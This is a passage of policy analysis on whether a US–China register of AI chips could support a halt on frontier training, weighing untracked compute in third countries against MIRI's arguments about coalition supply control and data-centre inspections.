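A register between the United States and China would miss the chips in every other country. By Epoch AI's count, those countries held about 18% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or nearly three million H100-equivalents. That is 12 times the number that would go untraced under Plan A's estimate. American companies own some of these chips and could declare them, but a Chinese or American company could also move a secret project to a country that had made no commitments.

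MIRI answers that a coalition including the United States, China and their allies would control nearly all the supply of new chips. It could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out and let members use its monitored data centres. Most countries with many chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so they would have strong reasons to join.

MIRI also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete, but chips wear out slowly, and obsolete ones can still contribute to a forbidden training run. A halt that began with only two members would need the main host countries, such as Malaysia, to open their data centres to inspectors within months.
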